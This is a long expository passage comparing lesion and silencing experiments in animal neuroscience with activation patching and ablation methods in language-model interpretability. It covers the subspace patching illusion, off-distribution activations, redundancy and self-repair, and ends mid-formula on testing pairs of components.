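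The comparison group could not have revealed the seizures, because it accounted for differences unrelated to activating the cells, and activating the cells caused the seizures. Activation at that dose did reduce the number of attacks, but a count of attacks can't distinguish a calmer mouse from an incapacitated one, just as a logit difference can't distinguish restored knowledge from a broken model. The videos showed seizures in only some of the animals, so seizures may not explain the whole reduction.

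Lewis and colleagues recommend watching the animals, even with a cheap webcam, and reporting what the animals did before interpreting it. In another of their experiments, a sound warned mice of an electric shock from the floor, and some mice learned to cling to the wall until the danger had passed. Software that scored fear by how long each mouse stayed still would have counted these mice as freezing in fear.

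## Checking that the effect comes from the part that was changed

Activating the mossy cells also set off neurons elsewhere in the hippocampus, and the resulting seizures made the mice look calm. Any intervention on a brain carries a similar risk, because every area sends signals to others. If an experimenter suddenly changes what one area sends, the areas that receive its signals may fail at their own tasks. If this disrupts a behaviour, the experimenter may conclude that the behaviour relies on information from the first area, even when it doesn't.

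### A skill that survives a lesion but not an injection

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues compared temporarily disrupting a brain area with permanently destroying it. They trained rats to press a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Each rat settled on its own precise sequence of paw movements. In an earlier study, the same laboratory had destroyed the motor cortex, which helps control movement, in rats that had already learned this skill. Those rats could still perform it when they returned to the lever 5 to 10 days later.

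The group then temporarily silenced the motor cortex in five trained rats by injecting 100 nanolitres of muscimol into the side of the brain that controls the paw each rat mainly used. The rats produced far fewer correctly timed pairs of presses, and their paw movements became irregular. Injections of salt solution on other days had no such effect, so the needle and the light anaesthetic did not cause these changes. Each test lasted only ten minutes, which gave the rats little chance to find another way of doing the task.

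The group estimated that the muscimol affected a much smaller volume than the lesions removed, so the drug's spread is unlikely to explain the difference. One rat took part in both experiments. Even the weakest dose of muscimol disrupted its pressing, yet ten days after the group destroyed its motor cortex, it performed as well as before.

In five other rats, the first press of some trials switched on a light that excited neurons in the motor cortex for one second. This also disrupted the sequence, even though the light was too weak to make a resting rat move. A 50-millisecond flash, tested in three of the rats, had a smaller effect in the same direction.

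### Why silencing Nif disrupts birdsong

Nobody has mapped the circuits behind the lever task well enough to say which area failed when the motor cortex was silenced. The zebra finch's song circuits are better known. An area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is thought to generate the song's timing. Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. The birds started singing again two days later, and their songs closely resembled their earlier ones.

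In five other birds, the group silenced Nif with 27 nanolitres of muscimol on each side. These birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were variable and unstructured, like the babbling of young finches. Adult birds without HVC sing in much the same way, which suggested HVC had stopped working properly.

The muscimol could have leaked into HVC. To test this, the group injected the same dose at a site 300 to 500 micrometres above Nif, closer to HVC, and the birds sang normally. In two birds, injecting a third of the dose into Nif disrupted the song just as badly. Both results count against leakage. Injecting salt solution into Nif had no effect.

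The birds with lesions had not sung for the first two days, so any early disturbance would have gone unnoticed. The group therefore implanted electrodes in 11 more birds, then destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC. Most of the analysis is based on the four birds in which the current destroyed more than 80% of Nif.

| Measure | Just after the lesion | Recovery |
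|---|---|---|
| HVC activity while the bird is silent | Falls sharply | About two-thirds of the way back in 3.4 hours |
| Singing | Stops | Resumes after 1.3 hours on average |
| Structure of the song | Some songs badly degraded | Normal by the second day |
| Pattern of HVC activity during song | Very different from before | Within its usual drift by the third day |
| Tempo | Slower | Still slow on day 4, or on day 7 in the birds with lesions on both sides |

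Passing a current through the brain might disturb HVC even if Nif survived. The seven birds with smaller lesions help rule this out, because they received the same current for about the same time. Across all 11 birds, the more of Nif the current destroyed, the more the activity in HVC changed, with a correlation of about 0.9.

HVC probably recovered through homeostasis, in which neurons that receive too little input become easier to excite. A computer simulation modelled HVC as a chain of 80 groups of neurons, each triggering the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons failed to fire, so activity travelled down the chain more slowly and often died out. When the simulated neurons lowered their firing thresholds slightly after each failure, the chain gradually recovered. As the simulation predicted, real birds sang more slowly and broke off early after the lesion. Other mechanisms could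 produce the same pattern, and because the song was still slow a week later, Nif may normally make a small contribution to it.

### Instructive areas, permissive areas and diaschisis

Otchy and colleagues call a brain area instructive for a behaviour if it supplies essential information or computation that the rest of the system cannot get elsewhere. They call an area permissive if the behaviour fails without its activity but takes no essential information from it. A radio's power supply is permissive because the radio cannot play music without it, but it does not determine which music plays.

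Rats need the motor cortex to learn the lever task, and young finches need Nif to learn a song by imitation. Both areas seem to be instructive for learning but only permissive for performing what the animal has learned.

Neurologists have long known of a related effect in patients called diaschisis, a temporary disturbance in parts of the brain far from the damage. Soon after a stroke, a patient may lose an ability even though the circuits for it are intact, then regain it over days or weeks. Some of this recovery happens without rehabilitation. A test in the first few days can therefore overstate what the damaged area does, while a test months later can understate it because other areas may have learned to do the same job.

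Researchers often prefer temporary silencing because it leaves no time for that kind of relearning, but it also leaves no time for diaschisis to wear off. A lesion that spares a behaviour is also inconclusive, because another area may have taken over. Otchy and colleagues could largely exclude a takeover because the skills returned without practice and in each animal's individual style. A bird that had relearned its song with a different circuit would be unlikely to reproduce every quirk of the original.

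### Three rounds of silencing in the visual cortex

Other experiments have produced conflicting results that are harder to resolve. In one, silencing the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers, made mice worse at a whisker task. Mice with the area permanently removed recovered within about two days, but only if they practised. They may have learned to use another area, or the barrel cortex may have been permissive all along. In another experiment, mice regained the ability to tell tones apart within hours of losing their auditory cortex, but not when light silenced it for just as long. Destroying tissue may therefore trigger compensation that silencing does not.

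These conflicts led Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity*, to propose a test that uses both brief and sustained silencing in the same animal. They tried it on the primary visual cortex of 13 mice. The mice licked for water when they saw a patch of stripes, and the experimenters varied the contrast to find the faintest stripes the mice could detect.

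1. For six days, light silenced the visual cortex on a third of the trials.
2. For the next six days, the light stayed on throughout each session, which lasted about an hour. The cortex worked normally between sessions.
3. The experimenters then went back to silencing a third of the trials. Their analysis covers four days of this stage, because some mice saw the wrong contrasts on the last two.

A transition day, half brief and half sustained silencing, separated each stage from the next. The possible outcomes point to different roles for the visual cortex:

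| Brief silencing | Sustained silencing | Brief silencing again | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deficit | | | The task does not depend on this area |
| Deficit | No recovery | | Nothing can replace the area, or the areas it supports cannot adjust to its loss |
| Deficit | Recovery | No deficit | The area was permissive, or the mice switched to another area for good |
| Deficit | Recovery | Deficit | The area is instructive, and the mice use something else only when they have to |

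The mice's results matched the last row. Brief silencing made them much worse at seeing faint stripes. On the last day of sustained silencing, they did about as well with the light on as they did without it on the first full day of the third stage. They may have recovered as early as the first full day of sustained silencing, but the preprint's text and a figure legend disagree about which comparison was significant. The deficit returned within half a session when brief silencing resumed.

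Quintana and colleagues also removed the visual cortex on one side in seven mice, which partly recovered over the following days. That experiment alone would have been hard to interpret because the lesion also led to the loss of many neurons in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, and this loss could have caused the remaining deficit. Sustained silencing imitates the lesion but can be switched off.

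The visual cortex could still be permissive if a downstream area adjusted to the silence during stage 2, then lost this adjustment once the cortex was active again. Brief silencing would then disrupt that area a second time, which would explain why it disrupted the mice's performance. Quintana and colleagues answer that the cortex was also active between the sustained sessions, so on this account the mice should have started each of those sessions badly. Instead, they did as well in the first fifth of a session as at the end of the previous one. This is good evidence against a slow adjustment, but a fifth of a session is roughly 11 minutes, so the comparison could have missed an area that readjusted within the first few minutes.

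The silencing was also incomplete. In recordings from three mice, brief light reduced activity in the visual cortex by 83% and sustained light reduced it by 76%. The mice could have learned to use the remaining activity, then gone back to relying on the full signal when it returned. If so, the cortex would still be instructive, but stage 2 would no longer be evidence of a substitute. The experimenters also silenced only the left side of the brain. They showed the stripes to the right eye, which sends signals mainly to the left side, but the right side may have helped.

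### What carries over to a network

A trained network has no homeostasis. Its weights stay fixed unless somebody trains it further, so ablating a component has the same effect on the thousandth run as on the first. Comparing brief with permanent removal was very informative in finches, but a researcher would learn nothing from it in a network. A network with an ablated component resembles a finch in the first hour after losing Nif, but the network does not recover.

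A component can be permissive, meaning that the model needs it to work properly even though it doesn't carry the information being studied. Suppose an attention head produces almost the same output for every prompt, and later layers work properly only when they receive that output. Setting it to zero would damage the model's answers about landmarks, so the head might seem to store facts about them. Patching avoids this mistake because it replaces the head's output on one prompt with its output on another, which leaves whatever the two outputs share unchanged.

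A rerun that is identical except for the patch proves that the patch caused the change in the output, but the patched value may have affected the output through a pathway that the network never uses on ordinary prompts.

### The subspace patching illusion

A layer's activation can contain thousands of numbers, and a concept may correspond to a combination of them. Researchers therefore sometimes use subspace patching, which sets one combination to its value in the source run and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that subspace patching can produce the expected answer through a part of the network that normally does nothing.

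Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input to its output. For an input $x$, the units take the values

$$h_1 = x,\qquad h_2 = 0,\qquad h_3 = x,$$

and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Unit 3 does all the work. Unit 1 follows the input, but the output ignores it. Unit 2 could affect the output, but it is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1 in the destination run and 5 in the source run. A researcher patches only the sum of units 1 and 2, leaving their difference and unit 3 unchanged. The sum has to rise from 1 to 5 while the difference stays at 1, so unit 1 becomes 3 and unit 2 becomes 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched unit 3.

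| What the researcher patches | Units 1, 2 and 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2, each with its own source value | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Only the sum of units 1 and 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Copying both units completely has no effect, but copying one combination of them appears to work perfectly. That patch uses variation in unit 1, which does not affect the output, to activate unit 2, which is normally inactive.

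Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the task with two names. They looked for a direction, or combination of activations, that represents which name comes first. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains the direction until patching along it gives the desired answer. They searched in an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for the task and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The figures are the average share of the right name's lead that each patch removed, and above 100% the wrong name tends to win.

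| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, minus the part with no route to the answer | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The three patches give consistent results in the residual stream but not in the MLP. There, most of the effect depends on a part of the activation that the MLP's output weights don't pass on, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthens the correct answer.

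In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who helped develop DAS, object to the word "illusion". They regard these effects as an ordinary result of how networks spread information over many units. They also argue that a genuine direction can fail the check in the second row of the table. In the toy network, they split the direction of unit 3 into a part that doesn't affect the output and a remainder, then patched along only the remainder. The output was 1.8 instead of 5, so unit 3 would fail the check even though it produces the whole effect.

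The figure of 1.8 depends on the length of the remainder, which is shorter than the original direction. Wu and colleagues did not rescale it to length 1, although Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires this. With rescaling, unit 3 gives the full 5, but so does the sum of units 1 and 2. The check can't distinguish the genuine direction from the misleading one in the toy network, with or without rescaling, because the network has only one output, so every direction leaves the same remainder apart from its length. The check can distinguish directions in the MLP in GPT-2 Small, which has 768 outputs.

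Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP patch made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this task, so a single direction that removes nearly half of the lead still matters. That seems reasonable, since the lead averaged about 3.5 points. Wu and colleagues' reply is stronger on a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, because many directions could force one particular answer without representing anything general.

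The two groups largely agree on the measurements. The −8% is the most useful result for judging whether GPT-2 Small normally uses this MLP to pass on the order of the names, however "illusion" is defined. Replacing all of the MLP's activations with those from the other prompt did not move the answer towards the other name. Either the MLP contributes very little to this signal, or it makes contributions that cancel out.

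### States the network never reaches by itself

No input puts the toy network into the state 3, 2, 1. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common interventions push activations outside the range that a model produces by itself. This is harmless for many purposes if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it is a problem if the unusual state activates a hidden pathway. The paper illustrates the problem with a small network that sorts inputs into two classes. Adding the average difference between the classes to an example from one class makes the network assign it to the other. In one of the paper's two cases, this switch depends entirely on a unit that is inactive for every natural example of either class. Neuroscientists have the same concern, and *Measurement, manipulation and modeling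 of brain-wide neural population dynamics* describes "within-manifold" stimulation, which keeps to a circuit's natural patterns, as an emerging challenge.

One precaution is to measure how far a patched activation lies from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags distant activations and labels them "pernicious" if they also have a sizeable effect. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, give a good reason not to rely on such labels. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful patches had depended on them. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", two common measures of distance did worse than chance at identifying these patches, because the patched activations tended to lie closer to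 normal ones than those from genuine successes did. The measure that *reward-lens* uses gave inconsistent results. DAS also tended to find the planted pathways when a model had them, presumably because they were easier to exploit than the model's own mechanism.

### Recording downstream activity

Otchy and colleagues could explain the ruined songs only because they recorded from HVC. Recording is easy in a network, where a researcher can save all the activations after the patch and compare them with those from ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues did this for the signal that the name mover heads receive from the MLP. Before the patch, that signal barely depended on the order of the names, but the patch made it depend strongly on the order.

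An unusual activation downstream may have nothing to do with the answer, however. Liu and Chen propose a test of whether the answer depends on it:

1. Run ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer as the patched run, and note the range of values that each later MLP neuron takes.
2. Repeat the patched run, but keep every later neuron within its range.
3. Measure how much of the answer's lead disappears.

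If most of the lead survives, the answer did not depend on the unusual activity. Liu and Chen scored the test by how often it ranked a success through a planted pathway as more suspicious than a genuine success, where guessing would give 50%. The test averaged 82% to 100% across models and tasks when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, it scored 39% to 70% in the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity instead of single neurons helped in only some of these cases.

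In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their ranges. The exception was a version of DAS that Liu and Chen had barred from the most obvious directions. About 30% of its successes on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious. Nobody can confirm that these used the wrong route, because there is no planted pathway to switch off. Keeping neurons within range can also make later layers compensate. The low rate for standard interventions is reassuring about ordinary patching, but the test would have missed nearly all unnatural combinations.

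### Patching a control site

The muscimol injection above Nif ruled out leakage into HVC. Activation patching has no such leakage, but a control site can still show whether any disturbance of similar size would have had the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends patching unrelated states for comparison, along with ablation and new sets of prompts.

Suppose patching one attention head reduces the lead of "Rome" by 5 points. The researcher patches another head in the same layer, whose output differs about as much between the two prompts. If the lead falls by 0.2 points, the first head's effect is fairly specific. If it falls by 4, the later layers may be sensitive to any disturbance of that size, or both heads may carry information about the landmark. A third patch, from a prompt with different wording but the same answer, would help distinguish these explanations.

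Patching the whole component is a particularly good control for subspace patching. In both the toy network and GPT-2 Small, patching more of the activation made the effect disappear, which should not normally happen if the component passes on the information through the chosen subspace.

### Varying the strength of the patch

Otchy and colleagues used several doses of muscimol, partly to check that the deficit did not depend on flooding the brain with the drug. A researcher can vary a patch in the same way by moving the activation only part of the distance to its source value:

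$$M(x) + \alpha\,[M(x') - M(x)].$$

Here $\alpha = 0$ leaves the run unchanged and $\alpha = 1$ is an ordinary patch. If the rest of the network responded linearly, half a patch would have half the effect. If half a patch instead reduces the lead by 1 point and a full patch reduces it by 8, most of the effect depends on how later components respond to a large change.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the measured effect of patching one component includes its interactions with other components. They prove that these interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched values, and become negligible if the model is nearly linear between the two. A small patch therefore gives a cleaner estimate of the component's own contribution, but that estimate applies only to small changes.

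A sudden jump shows which strengths to examine more closely, but it doesn't prove that there is a hidden pathway, since ordinary neurons have thresholds too. Strengths above 1 are the most suspect because they push the activation past its source value. Liu and Chen trained DAS on unmodified models, planted hidden pathways, and then applied the directions at up to four times the normal strength. In the two Pythia models they tested, between 39% and 63% of the successes on the pronoun task came mainly through planted pathways that drove neurons out of range.

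### Patching one path at a time

Path patching, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described in 2023, can show which route an effect took. To test the route from head A to a later head B, a researcher can do the following:

1. Save A's output from the source run.
2. Run the destination prompt with A patched and every other component before B held at its original value. Save the output that B now computes.
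3. Run the destination prompt again with A back at its original value, but give B the output from step 2. Let the later layers run normally.

Any change in the final run must have travelled from A through B. If patching A everywhere reduces the lead of "Rome" by 6 points and patching only this path reduces it by 5, the path through B can account for most of the effect. If patching the path reduces it by 0.5, the researcher's explanation is probably incomplete.

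The shortest path from a component to the output is the direct one, which skips all later layers. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) describes how to isolate this path by swapping the component's contribution to the residual stream just before the final calculation of the scores, so that the swap can't affect any later layer. Subtracting this direct effect from the effect of an ordinary patch leaves the effect that passes through later layers.

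After finding the path that carried the effect, the researcher also has to check whether the activity along that path changes with the landmark in unpatched runs. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, path patching would correctly trace the misleading effect from unit 2 to the output, but in unpatched runs unit 2 stays at zero for every input the network can receive.

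## Interpreting an intervention that changes nothing

If a lesion or a patch has no effect, the simplest explanation is that the behaviour doesn't depend on the part in question. An intervention can also have no effect when the part matters a great deal, because some of it survived or something else performed its function.

### When part of the target survives

A remnant of a brain area can be enough to support a behaviour. Slonina and colleagues cite evidence of this in the auditory cortex, and they rate how completely each method removes activity. Lesions rate high, drugs and cooling moderate, and optogenetics low to moderate. Drugs and cooling can leave the deeper layers of the cortex partly active. Optogenetics gives the finest control over timing, but it misses neurons that never make the light-sensitive protein or are too far from the light.

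Experimenters have to check that the removal worked. After a lesion they can examine the tissue, though sometimes only decades later. Bell and Bultitude mention that a post-mortem examination of H.M.'s brain found surviving parts of the amygdala and hippocampus, so some of what he could still do may have depended on them. Some researchers label a drug with a compound that shows up on a brain scan. The scan shows where the drug went, but not whether it silenced the neurons there. Recording from the target neurons tests this more directly.

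Silencing a whole brain area can leave a behavior intact even when silencing a few of the area's cells impairs it. Denny, Lebois and Ramirez (2017), in *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, review experiments on the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. Animals could still recall a memory after experimenters silenced the whole dentate gyrus. In other experiments, silencing only the 6–9% of its cells that had been active during learning impaired recall, while silencing a random group of similar size did not. Other areas may take over when the whole dentate gyrus is silent, but not when most of it is still sending signals. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as how long the silencing lasted. Denny and colleagues conclude that a null result shows only that an area is dispensable under the conditions tested.

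In a network, a researcher can read an activation back after overwriting it to confirm the new value. But the information may already exist elsewhere. If an attention head in layer 8 has copied information about the landmark to the end of the prompt, patching the activation at the word "Colosseum" in layer 20 may not change the output, even though the model used that position earlier.

An intervention may also change nothing because the replacement happens to favour the original answer. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the outputs of layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model with values from 15 other prompts. On average, this reduced a layer's direct contribution to the original answer to about zero, but the effects of individual replacements varied considerably, so using only one could have left much of the contribution in place.

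### Two pathways for eye movements

Monkeys have two main pathways for quick, voluntary eye movements, one through the frontal eye field in the cortex and the other through the superior colliculus in the midbrain. *Effects of frontal eye field and superior colliculus ablations on eye movements* (Schiller, True and Conway, 1979) reported that damage to either pathway caused only subtle deficits, but damage to both destroyed the monkeys' control of these movements. An experimenter who tested only single lesions might have concluded that neither structure mattered much.

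MIT's *The Neural Control of Visually Guided Eye Movements* describes one test in which monkeys picked pieces of apple out of slots in a board. After losing both structures on both sides, they could no longer direct their eyes at the apple, but they still picked out and ate the pieces. So the double lesion had not simply left them blind or too ill to take part.

The two pathways are not perfect substitutes. In earlier tests, monkeys without a frontal eye field had mild deficits and recovered rapidly. In *The effects of frontal eye field and dorsomedial frontal cortex lesions*, Schiller and Chou (1998) gave monkeys with the same kind of lesion a harder task, with two or more targets that appeared at slightly different times. They found large, long-lasting deficits that the earlier tests had been too easy to reveal.

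The remaining pathway may also need time to adjust. Bell and Bultitude describe an experiment in which researchers numbed the superior colliculus and then electrically stimulated the frontal eye field, which normally moves the eyes. In about half of the cases the eyes did not move, and in the rest, where they landed varied more than usual. Numbing the colliculus should have made no difference if the frontal pathway were fully independent. The recovery after a permanent lesion therefore probably involves some reorganisation, although sudden silencing can also disturb healthy areas downstream, as it did in the finches.

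A double lesion can mislead too. In another experiment that Bell and Bultitude discuss, removing either the amygdala or the hippocampus by suction had little effect on monkeys' ability to recognise objects, but removing both impaired it severely. The pattern resembles that of the eye-movement experiments, but the surgeons had to damage the neighbouring rhinal cortex to reach the two structures. Later experimenters damaged only the rhinal cortex and found similar memory deficits. When others destroyed the amygdala and hippocampus with a toxin that spared this cortex, the monkeys had no deficit. The original double lesion probably impaired recognition because it did more damage to the rhinal cortex, not because the amygdala and hippocampus can substitute for each other.

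### One hemisphere restores the other

Substitution can also happen within a single trial. Mice can learn to feel an object with their whiskers, wait for a second or two, and then lick left or right depending on where the object was. During the delay, neurons in a region at the front of the motor cortex fire differently depending on which way the mouse is about to lick.

In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) used light to briefly silence the premotor cortex in one hemisphere. The activity that specified the coming lick quickly returned after the light went off. When they silenced both hemispheres, it did not return by the end of the delay, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Li and colleagues also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects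 the hemispheres, and found that each side could maintain the activity by itself. Each hemisphere therefore seems to hold its own copy of the plan, and an intact copy can restore a disrupted one.

The behaviour alone would have given little sign of this. In a similar task with 27 mice, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021, *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*) found that silencing one side early in the delay reduced correct choices only from 83.9% to 77.3%.

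That average also hides large differences between mice. In some, each hemisphere kept its plan while the other was silent. In others, silencing the left hemisphere also eliminated the plan in the right, and neither recovered. These mice had felt the object with their right whiskers, which send signals mainly to the left hemisphere. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the object on the left, the right hemisphere became dominant. Whether silencing one hemisphere has a lasting effect therefore depends on the individual mouse and its training.

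Silencing a pair of areas does not always prevent recovery either. In *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex*, disrupting the cerebellum also disrupted planning activity in the motor cortex. The activity returned quickly afterwards, even when the experimenters had disrupted both sides of the cerebellum. The paper suggests that a third source, such as other cortical areas or the basal ganglia, may have restored it.

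### Eye movements that return after six days

Repeated silencing can stop working as the brain learns to do without the silenced area. Sato, Itokazu and colleagues (2019), in *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, trained mice to move their eyes towards a light. On randomly chosen trials, they silenced an eye-movement area in one hemisphere for the first second. Eight mice moved their eyes within that second on the following shares of trials:

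| | Silenced trials | Other trials |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 7.1% | 40.4% |
| After about six days | 44.5% | 52.7% |

The remaining difference after six days was not statistically significant. An experimenter who analysed only the later data might have concluded that the area had no role in the task.

Sato and colleagues also recorded from the opposite hemisphere in six mice. Of 415 neurons that responded around eye movements, the number that preferred the impaired direction rose from 18 to 69. The deficit came back when they silenced this hemisphere too, so this hemisphere had evidently taken over some of the silenced side's function.

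### Fish that look normal without a gene

Genetic compensation is a similar problem that begins before an animal is born or hatched. Losing a gene can cause the body to make more of the products of related genes, which then perform some of the missing gene's functions. According to El-Brolosy and Stainier's *Genetic compensation* (2017), researchers first reported this in 1969, after a knockout in yeast.

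Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, studied *egfl7*, a zebrafish gene involved in forming blood vessels. Knockout fish looked normal and grew into fertile adults, although a few (under 5%) had small brain haemorrhages as larvae. But embryos developed severe vessel defects after a knockdown, which blocks a gene's product temporarily without changing the gene. The experimenters did this by injecting a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that stops cells from using a gene's RNA to make protein.

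The researchers first checked how well each method removed the protein. The morpholino reduced it by about 80%. Human cells given the disabled gene contained almost none of the protein, so the knockout fish were unlikely to be relying on a partly working version.

The morpholino might still have harmed the embryos in a way unrelated to the gene. To test this, Rossi and colleagues bred fish that each carried one working and one disabled copy of the gene, and injected all the offspring. If the morpholino were simply toxic, it should have harmed knockouts as often as their siblings. The table compares the numbers of affected embryos with those expected from inheritance alone.

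| Working copies of the gene | Expected among 32 affected embryos | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 8 | 17 |
| One | 16 | 12 |
| None | 8 | 3 |

At half the dose, only 1 of 42 affected embryos was a knockout. The knockouts were largely protected, so most of the damage in their siblings must have come from losing the protein.

Rossi and colleagues then looked for what was protecting the knockout fish. The knockouts made more than five times the normal amount of a related protein, Emilin3a, while morpholino-injected fish showed no such increase. Injecting RNA for two emilin genes prevented the circulation defects in many morpholino-injected embryos. This shows that emilins can replace *egfl7*, though removing emilins and *egfl7* from the same fish would test more directly whether they do so in the knockouts.

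A later experiment found that defective RNA from the disabled gene triggers the compensation. The original knockouts, which looked normal, still made this RNA. Max Planck PhDnet's *Nature favours Nonsense* (2019) describes fish with a different mutation that made none. These fish lacked the same protein as the original knockouts, but they did not compensate and had severe vessel defects.

Genetic compensation does not explain every harmless knockout. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, a review of zebrafish research, notes that many differences between knockouts and knockdowns come from toxic or unintended effects of the morpholinos used for knockdown. Compensation can also vary with age, and may appear in older fish but not in younger ones with the same mutation.

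### Which substitutes a network can use

These cases differ in how long the substitute needs, which determines whether the same thing can happen in a network:

| What fills the gap | Time needed | Possible in a network with fixed weights? |
|---|---|---|
| A second pathway that was already working | None | Yes |
| Another part that reacts to the loss, as in the mouse's two hemispheres | A second or two | Yes, if it comes later in the same forward pass |
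| Neurons that change what they respond to | Days | No |
| Related genes that become more active | Within the first day of a zebrafish's development | No |

An exact rerun rules out slow compensation. The equivalent of a knockout would be to train a new network without the component, and that network might well learn another way to do the task. But an exact rerun can't rule out substitutes already present in the trained network.

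### Causes that single removals miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers systematically miss such substitutes. He starts with a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock alone would have broken it. The break is overdetermined, so someone who tested the throws by removing one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

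In a network, two neurons might feed a third that is close to its maximum output. Suppose neurons $A_1$ and $A_2$ each have the value 8 on the Colosseum prompt and 0 on the Louvre prompt. A third neuron, $B$, combines them and adds this amount to the lead of "Rome" over "Paris":

$$\frac{6}{1+e^{-(A_1+A_2-4)}}.$$

| $A_1$ | $A_2$ | Points added to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 6.00 |
| 0 | 8 | 5.89 |
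| 8 | 0 | 5.89 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

Patching either neuron alone from the Louvre prompt lowers the lead by only 0.11, a drop most researchers would ignore. Patching both lowers it by 5.89. Measuring effects on a continuous scale therefore does not solve the problem, especially if the researcher discards all components whose effects fall below some threshold. Denoising would find both neurons, as it did in the OR circuit.

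More varied prompts can also reveal effects that redundancy hides. Mueller imagines that $A_1$ responds to geographical terms and $A_2$ to political ones, while $B$ promotes the names of countries. If every test prompt contains both kinds of term, $A_1$ and $A_2$ look redundant. In a prompt about rivers, only $A_1$ may be active, and removing it will then have a large effect.

Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so removing one component still makes a measurable difference. He worries about the exceptions because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Searches would then miss those kinds more often, rather than missing a few components at random.

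The evidence is better for self-repair, in which a later component contributes more after a researcher removes an earlier one. McGrath and colleagues removed the output of one attention layer in their model and found that a later attention layer partly made up for the loss. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might teach the rest to compensate. Because the repair is partial, removing a component usually still has some effect, but a smaller one than its normal contribution would suggest. Hu and colleagues note that the amount of repair varies between inputs.

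### Effects that cancel before the output

A component can also influence an important part of the network without affecting the answer, because dependence is not always transitive. Mueller illustrates this with a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Ducking depended on the boulder, and survival depended on ducking, but survival did not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved.

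In an invented network, component $A$ sets both $B$ and $C$ to three times its own value, and the lead of "Rome" is $5 + B - C$. With $A = 1$, the lead is $5 + 3 - 3 = 5$. Setting $A$ to 0 also sets $B$ and $C$ to 0, so the lead is still 5. Setting only $B$ to 0 reduces the lead to 2. So $B$ depends on $A$, and the lead depends on $B$, but removing $A$ does not change the lead. $A$ raises the lead through $B$ and lowers it by the same amount through $C$, much as the boulder both creates a threat and triggers the response that cancels it.

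Mueller expects this to be common in networks, because a component usually influences the output through many paths. Dependence is more likely to carry over when all those paths pass through a single bottleneck, such as the complete residual stream between two layers.

Measuring an intermediate component directly can reveal effects that don't show in the output. An earlier search of Pythia 70M, a small language model, looked for features that help it continue a numbered list. These features were patterns of activation that a second network learned to separate out. One feature in layer 3 promoted the next item in a sequence, but the search found no features feeding into that one because it kept only features that affected the answer. Mueller repeated the search, this time scoring features by their effect on the layer 3 feature's activation. He found a chain that ran from features for particular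 numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. The new search also picked up features for citation markers, which may reflect only the texts he used.

### Following up a null result

Suppose a researcher patches an attention head from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum run, and the lead of "Rome" stays at 6. A reasonable follow-up would be:

1. **Confirm that the patch changed something.** If the head's output is nearly the same on both prompts, the patch replaced a value with itself, and the result says nothing about what the head does on other prompts.
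2. **Patch suspected substitutes together.** Good candidates are heads with similar outputs, and later heads whose contribution grows when the first one is missing.
3. **Try denoising too.** It can reveal a head whose effect a backup has hidden.
4. **State the smallest effect that the test could have detected.**

Without good candidates, the second step becomes expensive. A network with $n$ components has

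$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

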